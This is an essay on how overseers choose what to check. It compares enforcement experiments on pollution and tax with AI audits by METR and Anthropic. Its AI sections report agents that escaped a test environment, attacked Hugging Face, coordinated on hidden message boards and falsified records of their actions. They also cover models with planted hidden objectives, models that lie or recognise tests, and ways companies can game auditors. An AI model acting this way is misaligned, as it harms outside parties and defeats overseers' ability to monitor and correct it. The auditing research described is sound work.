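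Earlier versions were more favourable to the algorithm. In *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021), both methods uncovered the same rate of evasion, and the inspectors' cases led to larger fines because the inspectors had picked larger firms. A later abstract by Brockmeyer reports that the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. The 47% figure deserves caution because the estimates have changed so much, but the algorithm did not find more evasion than the inspectors in any version.

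It is also unclear why the tax office carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits. Brockmeyer reports that differences in the firms' recorded characteristics can't explain it. Inspectors may have used their discretion well by skipping firms they knew were poor targets. Or they may have been reluctant to work on cases a computer had chosen, in which case the experiment understates what the algorithm could achieve with willing staff.

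Discretion did worse in another Senegalese experiment, on property tax. Officials and an algorithm each helped to build a list of properties and what their owners should pay. The officials undervalued the richest owners' property, and the algorithm made the tax fairer. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, attribute the difference in performance to the officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. Knebelmann explains on the World Bank's blog that discretion helps when officials have specific knowledge of taxpayers but can backfire when their incentives or abilities differ.

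### Which results depend on local knowledge

The table separates the choice that each of the four main studies examined from the evidence that overseers asked for.

| Study | Choice it examined | Evidence requested | Does the result depend on good local knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air monitors | When to check | The same particle readings on every monitored day | No |
| Gujarat auditors | Who checks, who pays them, and whether anyone repeats the check | The same list of pollutants in both groups | No, but someone must be able to repeat the measurement |
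| Gujarat inspections | How often to check, and whom | Much the same inspection in both groups | Yes, for the threefold advantage of targeting |
| Senegal tax audits | Whom to check | Not part of the comparison | Yes, if inspectors chose better because they knew the firms |

None of these studies tests discretion over what evidence to request. The Gujarat auditors became much more truthful even though they worked from a fixed list. That list suited its purpose because the regulator already knew which pollutants mattered and how to measure them. An overseer of AI is less likely to know beforehand which records would reveal a problem, so an open power to request evidence could be more useful to it than to a pollution regulator, though these experiments don't measure how much more.

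The findings on timing and false reporting are the easiest to apply to AI, because they don't require the overseer to know the company well. A developer that knows which week an overseer will examine has the same opportunity as a county that knows the monitoring calendar. Repeating a random share of an auditor's safety tests would work like the engineers' visits in Gujarat, if the developer had kept the same version of the model. A developer can change a model's behaviour much faster than most factories can change their equipment, so the repeat tests might need to happen sooner.

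The findings on targeting are harder to apply. Gujarat's regulator has to decide which of about 20,000 plants to visit, whereas there are so few frontier developers that an overseer could examine them all. It would have to choose which models, teams and weeks to check within each company. Experienced inspectors might know which team tends to skip its safety tests, but a new overseer could be more like the property tax officials in Senegal and know too little to use its discretion well. It could test whether it chooses well by selecting some checks at random and comparing what they uncover with what its own choices uncover.

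## AI audits whose scope is settled beforehand

Outside auditors have usually needed a frontier developer's permission, so the two sides agree on terms before the work begins. METR carried out several such audits in 2026. The best documented one followed an incident at OpenAI.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Hundreds of the agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

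On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let three researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

### Seven questions and eighteen days

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
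- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the hacking exercises contribute?

The first six closely match questions that METR had published the day before in a proposal for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics from the proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

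In answer to OpenAI's extra question, METR reports that roughly 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This answer is useful, but it is about a test that other people designed. The excluded question, about training, concerned OpenAI's own work.

OpenAI also set the dates, from June 26 to July 13. It said that June 26 was when a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store, and METR had no mandate to check whether this had happened earlier. The end date had better support, because Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents on July 13, and the transcripts were consistent with this. Nearly all the evidence came from July 7 or later. METR saw one earlier transcript and relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps in between.

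By OpenAI's own account, the problems began before these dates and continued after them. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's systems after July 13. Leaving out the later events also weakened the evidence from inside the window. The agents had coordinated the attack on a message board, which OpenAI copied on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained access that could have let them edit or delete old messages. METR thought such tampering unlikely but could not check, because it had no transcripts from those last days.

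About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the investigators could not run it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers had no access either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would behave in a similar situation. METR's proposal had asked for that kind of access, according to The Decoder.

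METR could describe the general terms of the agreement whether or not OpenAI approved, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

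METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence, worth about $400,000.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,196

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. After they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts, and late on the last day it supplied a full copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments.

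OpenAI later explained that its staff had selected these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities that the agents used. This is a reasonable way to find out how a break-in worked, but it can't show how many agents refused to take part or what the others were doing, because it mostly picks out agents that were involved. The accounting rule that auditors can't generalize from items they picked for a reason applies here too.

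To measure how much was missing from its transcripts, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those. With so few messages, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then searched harder and traced six of the 15. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for authors that the search had overlooked, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

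METR had asked for broader data on August 3, before the second visit, but told OpenAI that the investigation could proceed with the existing data as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed, saying that a complete set would take much longer to assemble. On August 12, OpenAI sent its comments on METR's second draft and the 30% figure, and invited the investigators back to look at a fuller set.

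The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI found the set with a simple text search for any agent that mentioned the main message board between July 7 and July 13.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | 1,196 |
| How OpenAI found them | Signs of steps in the intrusion | Any mention of the main message board |
| Test of coverage | OpenAI traced 25% of about 300 messages on the attack | METR traced 99 of 100 random messages to a likely author, using both sets |
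| Estimated share of activity | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack | A little over 90% of activity on the board, using both sets |

OpenAI ran both searches, but METR could judge the second much more easily because it knew the exact search term. It could therefore work out that the search would miss agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages within the software store went through this board. METR found the estimate plausible but did not investigate it carefully.

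OpenAI knew the selection rule, but this did little harm because the two sides agreed on it a month after the agents had acted. OpenAI could still have used the rule to remove or alter transcripts, but it attested that it had redacted nothing, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. The message board was a partial check, since removing a transcript would have left messages with no matching transcript. OpenAI supplied the copy of the board, though, so it was not an independent record.

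Anthropic had a similar problem when it chose which transcripts to search. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found another set of tests with internet access, which included a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no other case as serious.

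Both companies could have made a wrong first selection without hiding anything. Anthropic disclosed the extra incident itself, and it found the missing transcripts because an outsider had asked for some. Even a narrow request can help a company learn what is in its own records.

### How the findings changed

After the first visit, METR told OpenAI in a draft that it could not draw confident conclusions, because it did not know how complete its data was and had barely had time to look at the full message board.

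On the second visit, the investigators had time to decode files from the board, estimate when each agent had acted, and trace some messages from writer to reader. Afterward, they better understood how the agents had reasoned about ethical limits, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been.

With the fuller set, they could put the agents' large joint projects in order and estimate that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack. They also found that they had misread "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board. They had taken it for a stage in one of the projects, but it was the name of an agent, and usually referred to one that had organised much of the work.

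METR's answer on concealment also changed. It had used an AI model to search the transcripts for deception, but the first search missed that agents had falsified some records of their own actions. Follow-up work uncovered examples, so METR ran a new search on the third visit and eventually found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries. The ones it noticed were small tests and easy to spot. If the investigation had stopped after the second visit, METR would have answered the question about concealment without this finding.

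Some limits remained even with nearly complete data. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them and produce well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators did not have time to absorb the results of several searches. Most of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that its investigators would have noticed.

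METR needed OpenAI's consent to follow up its findings. OpenAI consented twice, and the number of transcripts more than quadrupled, but the seven questions and the dates stayed the same. METR had some leverage because it was going to publish the investigation's limitations. A report that investigators had seen only 30% of the relevant activity would have been less useful to OpenAI than a report that they had seen over 90%.

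### Judgements of the investigation

METR called the investigation an excellent precedent, praised the staff who answered its questions at a busy time, and said the broader datasets had greatly strengthened the report. It also argued that outsiders are most useful when a company brings them in early. In this case, OpenAI was still investigating when the outsiders arrived, and its later report drew partly on their work.

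METR also disclosed that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and worried that a harsh experience might put them off. It said this influenced its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its claims and conclusions.

Critics thought three people and six days were far too few for an incident of this size. They also objected that OpenAI had kept the most important questions out of scope and could claim credit for an independent investigation while controlling what it published. If METR had displeased the company, OpenAI could have ended the visits or invited no one after the next incident.

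The criticism of the scope is hard to answer because no number of extra transcripts from those 18 days could have shown how training produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. The charge that OpenAI controlled the content is true of its redactions, but the published findings were still unflattering. They included mass participation in the attack, falsified transcripts, and agents that almost never considered warning a human.

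METR's proposal also partly explains the narrow scope. The Decoder reports that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggested narrower ones first to establish basic facts quickly. The terms make sense for a first stage, but the agreement did not provide for a second. Anyone who wanted answers to the excluded questions had to rely on OpenAI's report or on the subpoenas and EU requests that followed the incident.

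Forlini points out that OpenAI's report still omitted the exact instructions the company gave the agents, and that it contained less technical evidence than the report Hugging Face had published in July.

### An assessment that companies could leave

METR had accepted looser terms earlier in the year, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it hard to shut down.

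Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read that model's raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do and how it used and monitored them. Much of this information came from detailed questionnaires, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the report. Asking every company the same questions makes them easier to compare. But the answers are the companies' own statements, which accountants would not accept as enough evidence that a safeguard works. At Anthropic, METR could also use the findings of a separate exercise in which someone worked inside the company to look for weaknesses in its defences. METR hoped to arrange similar exercises at the other companies.

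METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could publish. Until a company approved some of that information for publication, it could leave without METR telling anyone. It could therefore read METR's conclusions about it before deciding whether to stay. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, the public report on the other four would look the same as if the fifth had never taken part.

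The exit option thus let a company withhold bad news in the way Dye described. A public list of every company that joined would have removed the ambiguity, but some companies might then have refused to join.

The companies could not veto the report as a whole, which METR presented as an improvement on earlier arrangements that required company approval for certain reports. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But each company could remove or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR disclosed these changes only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report omits some interesting details that supported its main claims, without noting where.

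METR also left out of its report some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but the lack of comparisons is a bigger loss. Customers and regulators would want to know which company had the worst monitoring, and embarrassment might have led that company to improve it.

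METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and it wanted clearer standards for later assessments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment to date of catastrophic risks from AI development. Both statements can be true because nobody had previously compared internal models at four leading companies with this much access.

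### Reviewing a company's own risk report

Some of METR's other audits started from a document the audited company had written. Anthropic publishes reports that make a case about how much risk its models pose, and METR reviews parts of them. Starting from a report limits the auditor differently than a list of questions does, because Anthropic chooses which arguments and evidence the report includes.

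In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. METR published its original review along with an updated one that accounted for planned changes, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. The review thus had an effect even though METR had no power to enforce its findings.

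Anthropic's August report had a public version and a longer internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

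The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not share the examples, but it could tell the public that they had lowered its assessment of the monitoring.

METR could not establish whether the internal version was complete, because Anthropic had selected the evidence for that version too and METR had no transcripts or staff interviews to check it against. METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's prepublication check.

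METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared the private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing their conclusions doesn't show how much the extra access helped.

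| Audit | What METR could examine | What the company could block | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and companies' answers | Non-public information about itself; it could also leave unannounced | Those METR judged highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers | Any non-public information except the general terms | Whether they affected important information |
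| Anthropic misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review | That Anthropic had made none |
| Anthropic research automation review, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had made any, and whether findings depended on them |

A redaction statement partly solves the problem of proving that a report is complete. Readers can't see the redacted evidence, but the auditor has seen it and vouches that it would not change the conclusion. Readers have to trust the auditor's honesty and its judgement of what is important. A company gains less from hiding a damaging fact if the auditor can say that the company removed something important.

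### Whether access by invitation can be a check

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed this arrangement for all frontier developers and compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. An evaluator with an employee's access may find a problem that nobody thought to put on a list of questions.

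Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected the comparison with banks in September, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

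METR's record only partly supports the worry about social ties. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence more than once, which an auditor swayed by friendships would be unlikely to do. But it has also admitted that its need for good relations with companies affects what it pushes for. Anthropic's power to revoke access seems the more serious weakness, because it would matter even if METR's staff knew nobody at the company. A bank can't end its examiners' access after a bad report, so they can ask for another document without worrying about whether they will be invited back.

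In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators at OpenAI, writes in a personal capacity that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could show to be true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. She worries that safety standards can't develop if outsiders have to rely on judgements without seeing the evidence for them.

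Anthropic answers that it can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic has a good argument for keeping attack methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding examples of poor monitoring, since other researchers might notice something in them that METR missed. If Cotra is right, a fixed list for AI, unlike Gujarat's list of pollutants, would have to leave out important risks or include tests whose meaning experts still dispute.

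### A list set by law in New York City

When a law sets an audit's scope, the company can't bargain over it. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose people for jobs or promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

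The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

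The list covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. A tool that rejects most older applicants could therefore pass even if all the figures are accurate. The city's rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer's version selects 40% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.5, while nine others of the same size select 40% of each. In the combined data, the selection rate for women is 38% and the ratio is 0.95, and all ten employers can publish that ratio.

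In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to a hiring tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit might not use any tool, might believe that its recruiters make the real decisions, or might be breaking the law, so the number of missing audits doesn't show how many employers broke it. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". They suggest that employers' discretion may also explain the good scores in the published audits, since an employer that expects a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

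The city could have investigated the silent employers. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) found that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. It had received two in the two years from July 2023. Rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part, and those who do may struggle to report it. When the comptroller's auditors made test calls about such tools to the city's hotline, operators failed to direct three-quarters of them properly.

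The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Both were applying the same law, so the department could have found many more problems without a longer list or new powers. Even with their more careful review, the auditors could not tell how many employers across the city use a covered tool, because the law doesn't require employers to register these tools.

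## Checking that an AI model's answers to an auditor are genuine

An overseer with the power to ask an AI system any question still gets its answers through the company that runs the system. If the company can tell which questions come from the overseer, it can answer them differently from users' questions.

Something similar reportedly happened to Japanese regulators looking for scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. Meta's Ad Library lets outsiders search its advertisements by keyword, so the regulators could choose their own search terms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked those terms, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. Meta did not introduce systematic checks on advertisers, so scams that other search terms would have found could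 stay up. Because Meta could see what the regulators searched for, their open power to search had much the same effect as a published list of places to inspect.

A model may also behave differently during a test even if the company has not instructed it to. An auditor therefore has to check whether the company passed on the model's real answers, and whether those answers reflect what the model does in ordinary use.

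### Hiding the auditor's selection

Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol for bias audits in which the auditor sees only a model's answers. The protocol measures the gap between the rates at which the model gives positive answers for two groups. If a lender's model approves 40% of men and 30% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. The model passes if the gap is within a tolerance set beforehand.

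An ordinary audit of this kind is fragile when the company knows the test cases. The smallest number of false answers that could turn a fail into a pass is

false answers = (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group.

With 400 test cases split evenly between the groups and a gap one percentage point above the tolerance, two false answers are enough. The protocol makes the company commit to many more answers than the auditor will read:

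1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases. Either can propose the set, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The company runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a code that commits the company to the table without revealing what is in it.
3. The auditor draws a smaller audit set from the candidates at random. It includes a few "canaries", which are cases whose true answers it already knows.
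4. The auditor sends an encrypted request for each answer it wants. The company's computer combines the request with the whole table and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. This technique, called private information retrieval, keeps the company from learning which answers the auditor chose. The auditor learns nothing about the rest.
5. The auditor verifies that the answers came from the original table, checks the canaries and calculates the gap.

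The candidate set is a fixed menu, since the company helps write it and knows everything on it. Only the selection is secret. The company must commit to its answers before the selection is made and never learns what was selected, so it can't falsify only the answers that the auditor will read.

The auditor can obtain a canary's true answer by putting the same case to the company's public service, as a customer would. The chance of catching a company that has changed some of its answers is

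chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *qs*)^*k*,

where *s* is the share of answers it changed, *k* is the number of canaries and *q* is the chance that it doesn't recognise a given canary. If a company changed 5% of its answers and would miss a canary 80% of the time, 20 canaries would expose it with a probability of about 56%, and 50 canaries with a probability of about 87%.

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three public datasets and calculated how often an auditor would catch a company that wanted to hide half of its gap. The results were best for racial bias in predictions of criminal reoffending, where using 50 canaries raised the chance of detection from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90% under the protocol. They were worst for a hate speech dataset in which the smaller group made up 8% of the cases and the gap was below one percentage point. There, 50 canaries raised the chance from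 1.5% to 2.8%.

The protocol roughly doubled the chance of detection in most settings, but this assumes that the company is cautious. A company that can't see the audit set has to allow for an unlucky draw. In all seven settings, the reported numbers of false answers match those of a company that removes its whole gap from the candidate set instead of half. A company that removed only half would be no more likely to be caught by a canary than in an ordinary audit. But it would fail the audit itself about half the time, because a random audit set would often show a gap above the tolerance.

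Retrieval is fast. Each retrieval took about a millisecond with a table of 128 kibibytes, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds with a table of 8 gibibytes. These times exclude preparing the table, which would probably be the main expense for a frontier developer. To hide 400 long agent tasks among 2,000, the developer would have to run all 2,000, and someone would have to turn each transcript into a score before the calculation could use it.

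The protocol assumes that a regulator can impose it, that the candidate cases represent the model's real work and that the company can't recognise the canaries. It proves that the company did not change the table after committing to it, but not that the table came from the model customers use. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still falsify answers across the whole candidate set. The canaries guard against this, but they would be hard to obtain for an unreleased model because the auditor could not query it as a customer. An auditor could avoid the shared candidate set if the company's model could process encrypted questions, but this currently takes far more computation and often requires changes to the model.

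### What access, data and computing each contribute

An auditor without canaries has to use other evidence to judge whether an answer is genuine. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much three resources help with this and with two other audit tasks. The resources are access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has), and computing power, which they measured by the size of the auditor's detection program.

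For each task, the researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job with different levels of access to the model. A model turns a question into an answer in a series of stages called layers. The probes with the least access received only the final output. Others also received the raw score or probabilities behind it, then the activations in the layer nearest the output, then those in progressively earlier layers.

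| Audit task | Models under audit | What helped most | What helped little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe | Access to internals |
| Detect a substituted answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals | A larger probe |
| Detect a lie | Four large language models | Access to the layer nearest the output | Deeper layers and a larger probe |

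The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny programs that take five numbers and output yes or no, and Goyal and colleagues trained them on computer-generated data. The results show what kind of evidence each task needs, but the exact figures may not carry over to a frontier model.

In the first task, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe was large enough to use them. A larger probe cut the error by 2 to 10 points, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. If a model says yes about half the time, an auditor who counts the answers to 50 cases from each group will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 cases from each group, the typical error falls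 to 1 point. An auditor of a hiring tool should therefore ask for more test cases before asking for the weights.

In the second task, the company sometimes reports the model's response to a different case from the one the auditor asked about, and the probe has to detect these substitutes. Goyal and colleagues score the probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen substitute as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

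Probes that saw only the final yes or no had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries, since a bare "yes" contains no trace of the question that produced it. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer nearest the question added 0.05. The layer nearest the question probably still carries information about it that later layers have lost. More queries also helped, especially with deep access, but the benefit levelled off at about 100 queries per model.

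Together, these averages give an AUROC of about 0.69. It would be higher with many queries, but at 0.69 the probe would be weak evidence for accusing a company over a single answer. The substitutes also came with genuine activations, though from the wrong case. A company might instead invent the activations. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing the answer, because the activations would have to be consistent across many layers, but the auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and many samples to detect it.

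The canary method can detect false answers from final outputs alone because the auditor already knows the right answer. This is consistent with the probe's failure, since the probe had nothing to compare the output with. If an agreement limits an auditor to final outputs and the auditor has no independent answers, permission to ask unlimited questions won't help it find substituted answers.

### Detecting lies

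In the third task, the company passes on the model's real reply and the auditor wants to know whether it is a lie. Goyal and colleagues used four models with downloadable weights and 24 to 72 billion parameters, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The models had been told either to be truthful or to deceive, and had then judged whether statements were true or false. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probes were given the question and the reply but not the instruction.

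Most of the gain from access came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 to the AUROC on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts partly made up for missing access. With 3,000 transcripts but no layers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, close to the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

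Probes using only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, where probes also kept finding more information in deeper layers. A rule that sets one access level for every developer could therefore give an auditor enough access to examine one company's model but too little to examine another's.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful purpose, switched to a different answer under similar pressure, or claimed the opposite of their established self-description. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes were trained on to 0.67 on the new ones. On the switched answers, probes for two of the models did no better than chance.

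More transcripts of the familiar kind usually made this slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie, which the other situations often lacked. A real auditor won't know what kind of lie to train for, so a high score on a standard collection of lies is poor evidence that a detector would catch a new kind. A developer that knew the collection could also train its model until that detector found nothing, which would make the score even less informative.

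Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should set access, data and computing power together for each purpose. They suggest that a company reluctant to open its model could offer more data or computing power instead. This would work well for the first task, fairly well for familiar lies and badly for substituted answers. Their estimates could be too high, because their charts show the best of 64 runs at each setting, or too low, because a different detection method might do better with the same resources. They did not test what an auditor could learn from the weights or the training data.

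### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested access to weights and training data in an auditing game with a model that had a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues recount that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both, the comparison can't show how much each one helped.

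In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 troubling behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. Half the versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the versions not to confess when asked.

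An AI agent then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
| A helper model that wrote varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
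| A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools sent the model many varied prompts, in formats that an ordinary chat window might not allow, without looking inside it. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the versions that had learned from documents, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% where the training against confession was milder. On the versions that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%.

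The standard scenarios provide rare direct evidence of how a fixed list affects an audit. There were 106 of them, mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage, and the agent could read the 50 most alarming transcripts while still asking its own questions. With the transcripts, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 when it relied on its own questions. The agent seems to have followed up other leads less well when it had the transcripts.

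Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up good evidence without improving the investigation. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. At other times it couldn't tell the relevant output from noise, or it saw the evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion. The SEC's examiners similarly had Madoff's account number at the depository but did not use it.

These results don't contradict those of the 2025 game. None of the tools in AuditBench searched the training data, which the successful team in the game had access to. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a better investigator might learn more from the activations. Even with the best tool, though, 42% of runs failed to find a behaviour researchers had planted, so an auditor who finds nothing should be cautious about declaring a model safe.

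### Models that recognise a test

In 96% of episodes in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. This can make any test less useful, whether the overseer uses a fixed list of questions or makes them up on the day, because the model may act differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

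*EvalDetectBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell that they are being evaluated, points out that this awareness might lead a model to behave well, or to behave badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and giving it a false purpose for the test worsened them.

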